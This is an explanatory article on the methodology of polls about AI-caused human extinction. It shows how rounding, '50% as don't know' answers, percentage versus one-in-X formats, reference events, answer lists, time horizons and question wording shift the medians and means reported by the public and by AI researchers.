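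The median of the invented answers is also less stable than it seems. Forty-nine people answered 10% or less, and the next six all said 15%. If two of those six had rounded down to 10%, the median would have fallen from 15% to 10%.

### Round numbers and "fifty-fifty"

Nobody in the example answered 13% or 47%. Real answers also cluster at a few round numbers, a pattern survey researchers call *heaping*. One cause is ordinary rounding. A person with only a vague sense of the chance has no reason to prefer 47% to 50%, and answering 47% would imply a precision she lacks.

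Rounding distorts answers near zero far more than answers near 50%. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million and types 1% has multiplied her estimate by 10,000. Yet if all twenty people who said 1% in the example had meant one in a million, the mean would fall only from 25.9% to 25.7%, and the median would not change. Readers therefore can't tell from the mean or median whether people who gave low answers think extinction is unlikely or practically impossible, which is one reason some researchers ask for one-in-X answers instead.

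The heap at 50% has another cause. In 1999 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued that many people who answer 50% mean "I don't know" or "it could go either way", rather than a one-in-two chance. In later experiments, Bruine de Bruin and her colleagues found that people gave this answer less often when shown a numerical scale from 0 to 100 than when they had to come up with a number unaided.

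The Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, tested more directly whether people use 50% to mean "I don't know". Interviewers asked people how likely they were to live to a certain age. When someone answered 50%, the interviewer asked whether living and dying were about equally likely or whether the person was just unsure. Most said they were unsure, even though they knew their own health, their habits and how long their parents had lived. Most people know far less about extinction by AI, so the share of 50% answers that mean "I don't know" could well be higher. Polls would need to ask a similar follow-up question to find out.

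When people answer 50% because they are unsure, they pull the mean toward 50%. This raises the mean on extinction, where most people answer well below 50%, but would lower it on a question where most others answer 90%. In the example, the fourteen answers of 50% contribute 7 points to the mean, more than any other group.

### Careless and joking answers

Some respondents don't try to answer the question. They may click through a survey for the payment, or type 100% because it amuses them. In 2020 the Pew Research Center estimated that about 4% to 7% of respondents in the opt-in sources it examined were bogus, compared with about 1% in random-sample panels. The problem can be much worse in particular groups. In a later opt-in survey by Pew, 12% of adults under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

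Those rates may not hold for Prolific, because panels differ. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities excluded 96 of 2,503 people (about 4%), and in April it excluded 79 of 2,523 (about 3%). These exclusions include people who declined to take part or didn't finish, so fewer failed an attention check. But attention checks catch only people who aren't reading, so someone who reads every question carefully and answers 100% as a joke will pass.

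Careless answers at the rates Pew found probably change the mean only modestly, and are far too few to explain a mean of 26%. Suppose 5% of respondents type random numbers between 0 and 100, and average 50%. If the overall mean is 26%, the mean among everyone else is still about 25%. Even if all of the 5% typed 100%, the others would average about 22%.

Random and joking answers distort the mean far more when the sincere estimates are small. If 95% of people had a mean of 1% and the rest answered at random, the overall mean would be about 3.5%, more than three times the sincere one. Such answers can also inflate small groups at the top of the scale. When a survey finds that 4% of people consider extinction certain, a few people answering as a joke could account for most of that group.

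An extreme answer can also be sincere. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorted the reasons people gave for disagreeing with the statement. In 23.4% of cases, they rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and smaller numbers argued that AI would stay under human control or was incapable of harm. A person who holds one of these views could sincerely answer zero. At the other extreme, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for decades, has put the chance of extinction above 90%. A pollster who discarded all answers above 90% as jokes would also discard sincere answers like his.

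### Which corrections are defensible

An analyst may want to clean the data before publishing a median. The example shows how much the median depends on which responses she removes.

| Answers kept | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 15% | 25.9% |
| All except 50% | 86 | 10% | 22.0% |
| All except 50% and 100% | 82 | 7.5% | 18.2% |
| All except 0% | 87 | 20% | 29.8% |
| All except 0%, 50% and 100% | 69 | 10% | 21.6% |

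Analysts who remove answers they consider unserious can end up choosing them according to their own view of the risk. An analyst who thinks the public exaggerates the risk could remove answers of 50% and 100%, with a plausible reason for each, and halve the median. Another who thinks the public is complacent could remove answers of 0%, arguing that nobody can be certain about the year 2100, and raise the median to 20%.

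A rule for excluding respondents is easier to defend if it is unconnected with their estimates and fixed before anyone looks at the results. Attention checks meet this standard, as does the rule Rethink Priorities used in its British survey, which excluded anyone who entered nonsense more than once. Such a rule can still skew a sample, for example if younger people fail attention checks more often, but it doesn't directly favour high or low estimates.

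A follow-up question can separate people who answer 50% because they mean an even chance from those who are unsure. If the survey is over and nobody asked, deleting all fourteen 50% answers assumes that everyone who gave one was unsure. It also assumes that, had they thought about it, their answers would have been spread out like everyone else's. A more cautious approach is to calculate the widest possible range. If all fourteen would have said zero on reflection, the median in the example drops to 5% and the mean to 18.9%. If all would have said 100%, the median stays at 15% and the mean rises to 32.9%. The range for the mean is wide, but the median cannot exceed 15% however the fifties are interpreted.

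Some corrections keep every answer and change only the formula, but the result can still depend on the analyst's choices. Forecasters often use the *geometric mean*, calculated by multiplying the 100 answers together and taking the 100th root. It gives less weight to high answers than the ordinary mean does. But a single zero makes the whole product zero, so the analyst has to replace the thirteen zeros with some small number. If she uses 0.1%, the geometric mean in the example is 6.6%. With one in a million it is 2.7%, and with one in a billion it is 1.1%. The respondents who said zero gave no hint of which number to use, so the sixfold difference between the highest and lowest results comes from the analyst's choice.

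## Percentages, one-in-X odds and lists of options

Hardly anyone who types a percentage gives a tiny one such as 0.001%, though the format allows it. In the 2018 survey of Americans about extinction from any cause, 34% put the chance within 50 years at zero and 19% put it at 1%, while only 5% typed a number between the two. Someone who thought the chance was one in 30 million would have had to type 0.0000033, whereas in the one-in-X format they would type 30 million after "1 in". No value of X makes the chance exactly zero, so the one-in-X format also rules out that answer.

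*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that frequencies may be more useful than percentages for chances below 1%, where percentages need decimals. This advice is about presenting a known number, but survey respondents have to estimate one, and the format may affect their answers. The most striking evidence for such an effect is from the public survey that accompanied the XPT.

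### The same people, asked twice

The Forecasting Research Institute first asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause and from AI. In a follow-up survey, it showed people from the same sample ten events of known probability, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in X in the phrase "a 1-in-X chance".

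| Extinction by 2100 | Median in the percentage format | Median in the one-in-X format, after the examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance that everyone dies amounts to 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance amounts to about 270.

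In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, explained the purpose of the follow-up. His team suspected that people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000, and hoped that comparisons would help. He recalled that Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission at the time, told a New York Times podcast that she had to be an optimist about human extinction from AI, and then put the chance at about 15%.

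The percentage answers look strange next to these comparisons. A 2% chance that AI ends humanity is 6,000 times a person's chance of being killed by lightning and 200,000 times a given newborn's chance of becoming president. When the follow-up showed respondents the newborn example, at least half put the chance of extinction from AI lower than that.

The relation between the two risks barely changed. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the percentage format, and 50% of it in the one-in-X format. Respondents apparently had a fairly stable sense that AI accounts for a large part of the danger, and hardly any sense of how large the danger is. (They may also have settled on one number and scaled the other to fit.)

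In the follow-up, the institute went back to people it had already asked for percentages, rather than randomly assigning people to different versions of the question. They had already thought about the question once, and being asked again, this time with a page of statistics, can suggest to people that their first answer was wrong. People who agree to a second survey may also differ from those who don't, so the cleanest comparison would include only those who answered both times.

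### How far individual answers moved

The ratio of 600,000 between the medians doesn't show that a typical respondent cut her estimate by that factor. If many people were already near zero in the percentage format, a modest number of people changing their answers could have moved the median to the lower figure. Here are 100 invented respondents whose answers produce the institute's two medians for AI in two very different ways.

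| People | Answer in percentages | One-in-X answer if mainly the doubters move | One-in-X answer if everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0% | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |
| 26 | 1% | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 60 million |
| 4 | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 30 million |
| 4 | 2% | 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million |
| 12 | 5% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 12 million |
| 14 | 10% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 6 million |
| 18 | 50% | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1.2 million |
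| **Median** | **2%** | **1 in 30 million** | **1 in 30 million** |
| **Mean** | **11.4%** | **11.1%** | **About 1 in 5 million** |

If mainly the doubters change their answers, 48 of the 100 people repeat what they said before. Another 48, who had typed 0% or 1%, can now say how small they think the chance is, and the other four change from 2% to something tiny. The mean hardly changes. If everyone changes their answer, nobody still thinks extinction is at all likely, and the mean falls sharply along with the median. Readers can't distinguish these cases from the median alone, though public opinion differs greatly between them.

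Other data suggest that the truth lies somewhere between them. In the percentage format, the public's answers about AI varied much more, in orders of magnitude, than those about nuclear war or natural causes, as one would expect if many answers about AI were at or close to zero and many others were not. But the doubters alone probably can't explain the result for extinction from any cause. In the 2018 survey, about 36% of people put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 1% or less. The follow-up median was 1 in 15 million, so at least half of the respondents gave that answer or a smaller one. If the institute's sample resembled the one from 2018, at least 14% of respondents must have dropped from above 1% to 1 in 15 million or less.

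### Odds or examples?

The institute changed the number format and added the reference events at the same time, so its results can't show which change lowered the answers. Readers of the tournament report debated this online. One attributed the lower answers to the odds format. He reasoned that people hear "one in a million" in connection with lotteries, but hear percentages about things like elections, where the chances usually lie between 5% and 95%. He thought someone who means "possible, but extremely unlikely" will therefore pick very different numbers in the two formats. Another reader expected the examples to matter more, because so many of them were very rare events. Showing the same examples as percentages, with lightning at 0.0003%, would help settle the question.

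*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* gives the first reader some support. It reports that people generally find a "5% chance" less risky than "1 in 20". If the same probability sounds worse as a frequency, someone who wants to convey a slight risk has to choose a smaller probability when answering in frequencies.

Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor found both parts of this pattern in a 2000 study. They gave clinicians summaries of real psychiatric patients and asked how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of leaving hospital. Clinicians who answered in frequencies, such as 10 out of 100, gave lower estimates on average than those who answered in probabilities. But when clinicians were given someone else's estimate, frequencies alarmed them more. About 21% refused to discharge a patient said to have a 20% chance of committing violence,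 but 41% refused when told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would do so. The researchers thought that frequencies frighten people more because "20 out of 100" makes them picture the 20 patients who become violent.

Effects of this kind are far too small to explain a factor of 600,000. They also involved frequencies out of a fixed total, which may bring different images to mind than "1 in 30 million" does.

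The case for the examples rests on anchoring, in which a number influences a later estimate even when it is irrelevant. In the best-known demonstration, published in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, in front of their subjects. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked the subjects to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65.

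The reference events in the follow-up are accurate and came from researchers, so people had more reason to rely on them than on a wheel. X can also vary far more than a percentage of countries can. Someone who starts from 1 in 10 million and decides that extinction is "a bit less likely than that" is already at 1 in 20 million or 1 in 30 million.

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the institute later surveyed the public again with a different set of examples, leaving out the least likely ones, and several respondents chose the lowest number on the new list. Those people evidently took their answers from the examples. Karger thought they may have been badly miscalibrated, or may just have wanted to say that the risk was very low. In either case, the researcher's choice of the lowest example determines the number recorded for them.

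This makes it likely that the examples caused much of the difference, but the format could also have had a large effect. Even if the examples accounted for a factor of 1,000, the "1 in X" wording and asking a second time would have to account for the remaining factor of 600. The people who copied the lowest example might also have chosen a tiny number without any examples.

### Whether experts would move as well

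The XPT collected its experts' and superforecasters' estimates as percentages, so the same doubt applies to them. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, replied to the readers that the size of the effect on the public had surprised the staff. He expected tournament participants to be less affected, because most experts had already formed views on these risks and superforecasters are more fluent in probabilities.

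The reader who had raised the subject agreed that experts' estimates would move less than the public's, but pointed out that the shift could still be large, since the public's moved by almost six orders of magnitude. If experts' estimates moved by only four, their 3% for extinction from AI by 2100 would become about 1 in 330,000, and people would stop citing it as a reason to take the risk seriously.

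The study by Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor gives some support to the reader's view. The format affected the clinicians' estimates even though they were judging the kind of danger they dealt with at work and could learn from what happened to earlier patients. But a clinician reading about an unfamiliar patient has to form a new judgement, whereas an AI researcher who has been saying "10%" for years can convert it to "1 in 10" in her head. She could give the same answer in every format because she remembers it, even if it is wrong.

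By September 2024 the institute had not tried the one-in-X format with reference events on experts or superforecasters. It had begun a larger experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, on how people estimate low and middling probabilities. Participants estimate the frequency of events for which researchers already know the answer, such as deaths from lightning or falling refrigerators, in several formats, so that researchers can compare the formats' accuracy. After a few hundred people had answered, some formats were producing more accurate estimates than others, though Karger did not know whether this would hold up. In late 2025 a staff member, again writing personally, said that the institute was also testing framing effects in its surveys of AI experts.

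The format that does best in such an experiment might not be the best one for questions about extinction. Last year's statistics are a good guide to how many people lightning will kill this year, but there are no such statistics for extinction by AI. Karger proposes moving toward questions like that in stages, for example by asking how likely it is that lightning will kill a random person 50 years from now. Past records would still help with that question, but people would also have to think about how technology might change.

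### Choosing from a list

Many surveys avoid the problems of typed answers by offering a list of probabilities. Respondents don't have to handle decimals and can't enter impossible values such as 500%. But the pollster must choose which probabilities to include, and the list then works much like a set of reference events.

In Spencer Greenberg's 2017 surveys about extinction within 50 years, six of the eighteen options were below 1%, so somebody choosing at random would pick one of them a third of the time. When people typed their answers in the 2018 survey, only 5% gave a number above zero and below 1% for the same period. A list makes very small probabilities as easy to choose as any others, so people who would have typed 0% or 1% can choose among options that span several orders of magnitude.

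This also makes the median less stable, which helps explain how Greenberg could get medians as far apart as 1% and 0.00001% from identical wording. (The 2018 write-up of his results gives the lowest median twice as 0.00001% and once as 0.0001%. The second figure is probably a slip, but even if it is correct, the medians differ by a factor of 10,000.) Suppose 49% of a sample choose 0.00001% or less and 51% choose 1% or more. The median is then at least 1%, but if just over 1% of the respondents switch from the high group to the low one, it falls to 0.00001% or below. With typed percentages, the same switch would probably have moved the median from 1% to 0%, which would have attracted little attention.

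The share of people with high estimates was much steadier in Greenberg's surveys, with between 11% and 18% of respondents putting the chance at 50% or more. The means fell in a similar range, as expected, since high answers make up most of the mean. The share of people above a fixed probability is therefore more useful than the median for comparing surveys that use the same list.

Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley used a list with a very different lower end. In 2013 they asked 2,073 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia how likely it was that humans would be wiped out within 100 years. The lowest option was 1 in 100, labelled "No chance, almost no chance", and 2 in 10 was a "Slight possibility". In the results, published in 2015, 24% put the chance at 50% or higher. Among the Americans who typed a percentage in 2018, 13% gave an answer of 50% or higher for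 the same period.

Because each option pairs a label with a number, it is unclear which of the two people were choosing. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million will agree with "almost no chance", but the number beside it, 1%, is 10,000 times their estimate. Someone who thinks extinction is a slight possibility will choose the option with that label, which is paired with 20%. An analyst who uses only the numbers will record that answer as a 20% estimate, even though the person may have meant much the same as people who typed 1% in other surveys.

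Both labels match a scale that the economist Thomas Juster devised in the 1960s to predict what households would buy. Its eleven options are 1 in 100, each step from 1 in 10 to 9 in 10, and 99 in 100. That range is sensible for predicting whether someone will buy a car this year, but it gives a question about extinction six options at 50% or higher and only one below 10%. If Randle and Eckersley used the whole scale, someone answering at random would have had a better than even chance of choosing 50% or higher, as 24% of respondents did.

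The difference between 24% and 13% can't be attributed to the list alone, because the surveys also differed in country, year and recruitment. But Greenberg's respondents could choose among six probabilities below 1%, while Randle and Eckersley's had none, so only Greenberg's survey could produce a median of 0.00001%, whatever people believed.

### What people learn from a scale

Respondents also use a list to work out what a normal answer is. In 1985 the psychologist Norbert Schwarz and his colleagues asked Germans how much television they watched each day. Some chose from a list that ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours". Others chose from a list that started at "up to two and a half hours" and went up from there. Of the people given the first list, 16% reported watching more than two and a half hours a day, compared with 38% of those given the second.

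Schwarz's explanation is that people assume the researcher knows how much television is usual and has put that amount near the middle of the list. Someone who can't remember exactly how much she watches thinks of herself as fairly average, so she picks an answer near the middle. The effect is weaker when people remember the facts well. People have no memories to draw on when they estimate the chance of human extinction, so we would expect them to rely on the list even more.

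A list of options for the chance of extinction that runs from 1 in 100 to 99 in 100 therefore suggests to respondents that informed people consider something like 50% an ordinary view and 1 in 100 an extreme one. A list with a third of its options below 1% suggests that tiny probabilities are respectable. The researcher may not have intended either message, but respondents have little other information to guide their answers.

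Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor also tested different response scales with their clinicians. Those whose scale had more steps among the small probabilities judged patients less likely to harm someone. The difference remained when clinicians were trained to make such judgements, and when they were asked for frequencies instead of probabilities. This matters for the dispute about the XPT survey because it shows that the range of available numbers can lower people's estimates even without a change from percentages to odds.

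Offering fewer options could make the list less suggestive, but research on forecasting suggests it could also make the estimates less accurate. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which tries to give early warning of mass atrocities, quotes the psychologist Barbara Mellers on a study of geopolitical forecasts. She and her colleagues found that scales with too few categories made forecasts less accurate, especially for the best forecasters. Her co-author Jeffrey Friedman added that precision helped most with very rare events.

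However, those forecasters had practised on questions with known outcomes, and had reasons for preferring 3% to 5%. Most people asked about extinction have no such practice. Additional options let the few with a precise view express it, but also suggest more answers to everyone else. If a pollster offers options down to one in a billion, some people will choose it, and the pollster can't tell from their answers who had that number in mind beforehand.

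### Is the low figure the true one?

There is a case for treating 1 in 30 million as the public's real opinion and 2% as a product of the percentage format. The follow-up gave people more to work with, since comparing extinction with death by lightning is arguably easier than producing a number from nothing. Respondents could have chosen any probability from a coin toss downwards, and those who still believed their first answer was 2% could have typed 50, for 1 in 50.

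Reference events can also make estimates more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed below one in a million. Karger then told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that stings probably kill more people and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger gave the correct figure as about 1 in 50,000, which means her first guess was too low by a factor of at least 20 and her second by a factor of 1.4.

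The lightning example raised Rodriguez's estimate, so reference events don't always push answers down. It helped because she knew that lightning deaths have become rare while allergies to stings are fairly common, so she could work out which danger kills more people. Knowing how often lightning kills someone doesn't help in the same way with AI, because lightning has no bearing on what AI might do. This was also only one person answering one question, and Karger said he did not know whether such examples improve estimates on average.

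The institute could just as honestly have used only common events as examples, such as rolling a five with a die (1 in 6) or dying in a car crash (about 1 in 100 over an American's lifetime). Respondents would probably then have given much higher answers, and somebody could have presented those as the public's real opinion. So the low figure depends on the examples, just as the high one may depend on the range from 0 to 100.

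The examples might also have led people to answer too low because humanity has never gone extinct. Yudkowsky (2008), in an essay on biases in judgements of global risks, suggested that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction for this reason. Next to events that have happened many times, such as deaths by lightning and Americans becoming president, something that has never happened seems to belong at the bottom of the list. But the fact that extinction has never happened is weak evidence that the risk is low, since nobody would be here to answer a survey if it had.

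The follow-up figure for extinction from any cause also looks too low as an estimate of the actual risk. Toby Ord puts the risk from an asteroid alone at about one in a million over a century. The median answer for all causes was 1 in 15 million by 2100, a period about a fifth shorter. If Ord is right, that median is too low by a factor of more than ten, even before adding the risk from nuclear war, pandemics or AI. Respondents may still have answered sincerely, since most of them have presumably never heard of Ord's estimate. But the result shows that giving people reference events, even accurate ones, doesn't guarantee a realistic answer.

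Some answers may also reflect mistakes with the one-in-X format, in which a larger number means a smaller chance. When Isaac Lipkus and his colleagues asked well-educated American adults in 2001 whether 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 was the biggest risk, about a fifth chose wrongly. Someone who makes this mistake could type ten million to express alarm and be counted among the most sceptical people in the survey. The examples should have made the error less common, because they paired the coin toss with a small number and the presidency with a large one.

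None of this makes the 2% figure more reliable. People who answer in percentages seldom give a figure between zero and 1%, and Khan's 15% suggests that some of them choose a number that would be low for an election but is very high for human extinction. The asteroid check can't confirm the percentage answers either, because it rules out only some very low figures for extinction from all causes and is compatible with both one in ten thousand and 5%.

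The two medians for AI, 2% and 1 in 30 million, have no obvious midpoint. Their ordinary average is 1%, because the smaller number contributes almost nothing. Their geometric mean, which lies halfway between them in orders of magnitude, is about 1 in 39,000. These two averages differ by a factor of almost 400, and there is no reason to think that the typical respondent believed either.

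## Time horizon, wording and conditions

Two surveys can use the same answer format and still ask about different things. One may ask about extinction by 2100 and another about extinction at any time. One may count only futures in which everybody dies, while another also counts those in which people survive but permanently lose control of their fate. A longer period or a broader definition can't make the event less likely, but people sometimes give it a lower probability anyway.

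### One percent in 50 years, 20% in 500

The 2018 survey of 395 Americans shows how the public's estimates change with the time horizon, though it asked about extinction from any cause, not just AI. An intern at the Centre for Effective Altruism ran it on 24 July through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. Each respondent typed a percentage chance of extinction within 50, 100 and 500 years, in random order. The analysis left out anyone who typed a number above 100.

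| Period | Median | Mean | Share answering 0% | Share answering 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 1% | 8% | 34% | 6% |
| 100 years | 5% | 16% | 20% | 13% |
| 500 years | 20% | 29% | 7% | 30% |

The estimates rise with the period, as they should. One way to check whether they rise by a sensible amount is to assume that the risk is the same every year. If the chance of extinction in 50 years is 1%, the chance of surviving 100 years is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, so the chance of extinction is about 2%. Over 500 years, or ten 50-year periods, the chance of extinction is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. The same calculation can start from any of the three medians.

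| Median taken as correct | Implied for 50 years | Implied for 100 years | Implied for 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% in 50 years | 1% | 2.0% | 9.6% |
| 5% in 100 years | 2.5% | 5% | 22.6% |
| 20% in 500 years | 2.2% | 4.4% | 20% |

The 100-year and 500-year medians are consistent with each other. The 50-year median is less than half of what either implies, but rounding could explain much of the gap, since someone who thinks the chance is a little over 2% may well type 1%.

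Respondents may also have expected the risk to rise, perhaps because the most dangerous technologies don't exist yet. Taken literally, 1% in 50 years and 5% in 100 mean that the second half-century carries a risk of about 4%, four times that of the first. But the median for 500 years implies that the risk then falls to about 2% per half-century. Most people probably just picked round numbers that felt right for each period, although someone could defend the pattern by arguing that humanity will eventually learn to manage its technologies.

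The mean estimates also rise faster with the time horizon than they would under a constant risk. If someone puts the chance of extinction within 50 years at *p*, a constant risk implies a chance of 2*p* − *p*² within 100 years. The survey's 50-year estimates had a mean of 8% and a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, so a constant risk would give a 100-year mean of 12.8%. The actual 100-year mean was 16%.

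The zeros are harder to take literally. Someone who believes the risk is constant and exactly zero must answer zero for every period. Yet 34% answered zero for 50 years and only 7% did so for 500, so at least 27% of respondents either expected the danger to begin later or rounded down a small number. A person who puts the chance at 0.4% in 50 years would naturally answer 0, and could consistently answer 4% for 500 years.

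None of this shows what any one person believed. If everyone had believed the risk was constant over time and had given exact numbers, the medians would have followed the formula, because the formula keeps people in the same order from lowest to highest. If people disagree about *when* the danger comes, the median answer can come from a different person in each period, as in this invented group of three.

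| Respondent | 50 years | 100 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, who thinks the danger lies far ahead | 0% | 5% | 60% |
| Ben, who thinks it grows slowly | 1% | 2% | 20% |
| Carla, who thinks the next 50 years decide everything | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| **Median** | **1%** | **5%** | **20%** |

The group's medians match those of the survey, but nobody in it gave that set of answers.

### What happens when people see only one deadline

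Each respondent in 2018 answered for all three periods. Someone who has just answered 5% for 100 years can hardly answer 3% for 500, and will probably feel obliged to give a number above 5%. The survey therefore shows that people know a longer period means more risk, but not that a poll about the risk by 2100 would get higher answers than a separate poll about the risk by 2050. Because the questions came in random order, a better test would compare only each person's first answer. That would leave about 130 people per period, but the published results don't include this comparison.

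Split-sample experiments on other subjects suggest that people who see only one deadline pay little attention to it. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe one in *Superforecasting* (2015). Ordinary forecasters put the chance that Syria's Assad regime would fall at 40% within three months and 41% within six. If the risk were constant, 40% in three months would imply 64% in six. Superforecasters gave 15% for three months and 24% for six, much closer to the 28% that a constant risk would imply.

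*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a survey that included a randomised test of the deadline among AI researchers. AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016, ran the survey in 2023. Each researcher saw one of three versions of a question about extinction or disempowerment, chosen at random. AI Impacts had already used two of the versions in 2022.

| What the question asked about | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
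|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | – | – | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing this outcome | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% |

Adding "within the next 100 years" to the question left the median at 5% and lowered the mean by 1.8 points. The first version had 1,321 answers and the second had 655, so a gap of that size could easily arise by chance, though the data are also compatible with a real effect of up to about 4 points.

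The researchers may have ignored the deadline, as the forecasters did with Syria, but they also had a good reason to give similar answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a combined forecast of a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Someone who expects the dangerous period to come within a few decades would add little risk for the years after the first century. A constant yearly risk, though reasonable to assume for asteroids, is therefore a poor assumption for AI. Much shorter deadlines, such as 2030 and 2060, would better test whether researchers pay attention to the date. It is unclear how the public would respond to any pair of deadlines for AI.

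An estimate's deadline matters to readers even if respondents ignore it. The L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, as putting the chance of human extinction from AI above 10% "within the next decade". The summary at the top of the article changes this to "this decade", apparently using the deadline from Coxon, who had written of a danger by the end of the decade. In September 2026, the first phrase meant about ten years and the second about four. If the risk is constant over time, a 10% chance over ten years is about a 4% chance over four. Other estimates have no deadline. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without specifying a period.

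### When a narrower risk gets a higher number

Some changes of wording seem to matter little. In the 2018 survey, some people estimated how likely humans were to "go extinct" and others how likely they were to "be wiped out", and the two groups' answers did not differ significantly. However, each group had about 200 people and the answers varied widely, so the survey could have missed a difference of four or five percentage points between the groups' mean estimates for 100 years.

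The wording about loss of control had a clearer effect on the AI researchers. In both 2022 and 2023, their median estimate for extinction caused by human inability to control AI was twice their median for extinction caused by AI. This is odd because the broader risk includes the narrower one, along with other cases such as a terrorist using an obedient AI to design a virus, so it must be at least as likely.

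If one person gave 5% for the broader risk and 10% for the narrower one, she would be contradicting herself. She would be claiming that, out of 100 equally likely futures, AI causes the outcome in five and does so *by escaping control* in ten. But each researcher saw only one version of the question, and two people can hold different views without either being incoherent.

Disagreement between individuals doesn't fully explain the result, because random assignment should give each version a similar mix of optimists and pessimists. In 2022, when only 149 and 162 people answered the two versions, it was quite possible that chance had put more pessimists in one group. Chance is a poor explanation for the 2023 result, because the means differed by 3.2 points, about 2.7 times the standard error.

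Rounding explains the doubling of the median but not the gap in the means. Most researchers gave round numbers, so the median tends to jump from 5% to 10%. In 2023, 51.4% of those who saw the loss-of-control version answered 10% or more. If 2% of them had answered 5% instead, the median would have fallen below 10%, and the medians for the different wordings would have been much closer.

The remaining gap more likely arises because a disaster is easier to imagine when the question names a route to it. In a 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman described asking one group of professional forecasters for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, even though it was judging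 a narrower event, because an invasion gives the countries a reason to suspend relations.

Some researchers may also have read the question about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing extinction as if the inability were already a fact and they only had to estimate its consequences. The chance of extinction *if* humans lose control can be much higher than the overall chance of extinction from AI, so a researcher who read the question this way could give a high answer without being inconsistent.

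The effect complicates an argument in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which argues that the typical researcher puts the general risk at 5% or more because even the narrower versions of the question had medians of at least 5%. This would follow if researchers consistently rated a broader risk at least as likely as any narrower risk it includes. But the loss-of-control version had a median of 10%, so by the same reasoning the median for the general risk should be at least 10%, and researchers who saw the general version gave a median of 5%.

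AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and presents the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The results came out in September 2026, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median for the general version rose from 5% in 2023 to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. A journalist citing only the median could write that researchers' fears had doubled. The median was again close to the boundary between two popular round numbers, since 51% of those who answered any of the three versions gave 10% or more.

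Portfolio also gives a mean of 18.2% for the three versions combined, but no separate results for loss of control or the 100-year deadline. The combined mean is almost the same as the general version's. That could happen if wording no longer made a difference, or if loss of control still raised answers while the deadline lowered them by a similar amount.

All these effects are small compared with the disagreement among researchers who read the same wording. In 2023, the middle 90% of researchers' answers to the general version ranged from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026).

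### What counts as the end of humanity

Surveys and forecasting studies have defined "extinction" in several ways, listed here roughly from the narrowest to the broadest.

| Event | Where it appears | What is enough to count |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction, not defined further | The 2018 survey and most polls | Whatever the respondent takes extinction to mean |
| Human extinction, with a threshold | XPT | Fewer than 5,000 people left alive |
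| Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | AI Impacts surveys | Humanity survives but permanently loses its power |
| Catastrophe | A study of 272 AI experts in late 2025 | More than a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy |

A median of 5% for "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" sets no lower limit on the chance of extinction alone. Two researchers could both answer 5%, one because they expect extinction and the other because they expect machines to take control but leave people alive, with only a one in ten thousand chance of extinction. AI Impacts chose the broad wording to cover every future that would effectively be the end of humanity. It acknowledges that the share of literal extinction is unknown and may be low, since some respondents described other outcomes in their comments.

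It is therefore wrong to call the 5% a risk of extinction, and doing so probably exaggerates how many researchers expect everyone to die. The distinction may not matter much to someone deciding whether to slow down AI if extinction and disempowerment are about equally bad. It matters more when comparing researchers with the public, who have usually estimated the chance of extinction alone. If both groups answered 5%, the public would be giving the higher estimate of extinction unless the researchers ruled out disempowerment entirely.

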